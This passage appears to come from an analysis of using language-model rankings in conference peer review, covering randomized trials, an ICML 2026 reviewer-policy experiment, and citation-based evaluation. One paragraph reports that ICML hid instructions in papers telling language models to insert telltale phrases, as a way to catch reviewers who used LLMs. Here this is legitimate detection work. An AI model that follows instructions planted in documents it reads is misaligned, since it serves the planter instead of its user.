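A conference that uses a ranking could test for adaptation by having people review a random sample of papers without AI. If authors were learning to raise their papers' rankings without improving the papers, the model's agreement with these reviewers should fall from year to year. With 500 papers in the sample each year and a correlation of around 0.4, the conference could reliably detect a fall of about 0.15. With 2,000 papers, it could detect a fall of about 0.07, but at four reviews each it would need 8,000 human reviews a year. It would have results as soon as the reviews were in.

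ICML 2026 tried something close to this. Authors submitting papers could require reviewers who used no language models, or accept reviewers who used them to understand papers and polish text. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either kind, Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 to the stricter policy. This made almost no difference to average scores (3.31 against 3.32 on a six-point scale) or acceptance rates (27.0% against 26.5%).

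The trial also showed how hard it is to keep language models out of reviews. In a sample of reviews of the papers moved to the stricter policy, Pangram's detector classed only 59% as human-written, compared with 37% under the looser policy. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the stricter policy admitted using a language model. ICML hid instructions in the papers for language models to insert two telltale phrases into their output, and it rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers it caught this way. This method flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the stricter policy because it could detect only some kinds of use.

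The order of papers could differ even when average scores are equal. The organisers could test for this with their existing data by ranking the papers with a language model and checking whether the ranking agrees better with reviewers under the looser policy. If it did, AI assistance would be making reviewers' scores more like the model's. The test would probably understate the effect, because so many reviewers broke the rules.

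Authors in the ICML trial had agreed to either policy, so the ethical problem was small. The problem would be larger at a conference where most decisions were based on a model's ranking, because some papers would be judged by people and the rest by the model. The conference could apply the ranking to every paper and collect human reviews only for comparison, but reviewers might then take less care. Human reviewers may also favor the same kinds of papers as the model, so comparing the ranking with their reviews can reveal a change in agreement but can't show that the ranking was valid to begin with.

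### Accepting disputed papers at random

The most informative trial would use papers on which the model and the committee disagree. The committee would first decide without seeing the ranking. The organisers would then accept a random half of the papers that only the model chose and a random half of those that only the committee chose. Several years later, researchers would compare the two groups, matching accepted papers with accepted ones and rejected papers with rejected ones, so that the benefits of acceptance could not favour either side.

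If the logarithm of citations again has a standard deviation of 1.2, the trial would need about 680 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in typical citations. A large conference has enough disputed papers, since GPT-4o mini and the ICLR 2024 committee disagreed about 1,317 papers in each direction.

But the organisers would have to reject about 340 papers that the committee wanted to accept, and a rejection can delay a student's degree or a job application. Authors would have to consent before they knew the decision. The organisers would also have to keep secret which papers got in by lottery, since readers might otherwise avoid them.

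A gentler version would accept everything the committee chose and use a lottery only to add papers that the model favoured. No author would lose a place, and researchers could still compare the committee's choices with the added papers. Adding 680 papers would have made the ICLR 2026 programme about 13% larger. The organisers could exclude any paper in which a reviewer had found a fatal flaw, but the trial would then not test the model on such papers.

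NeurIPS also accepted papers chosen by either committee in its 2014 experiment, but both committees were human and there was no lottery. A trial with a model would take as long as a sealed ranking to produce citation results. Papers on fashionable topics would still tend to get more citations, so researchers should also ask new experts to check the disputed papers for errors.
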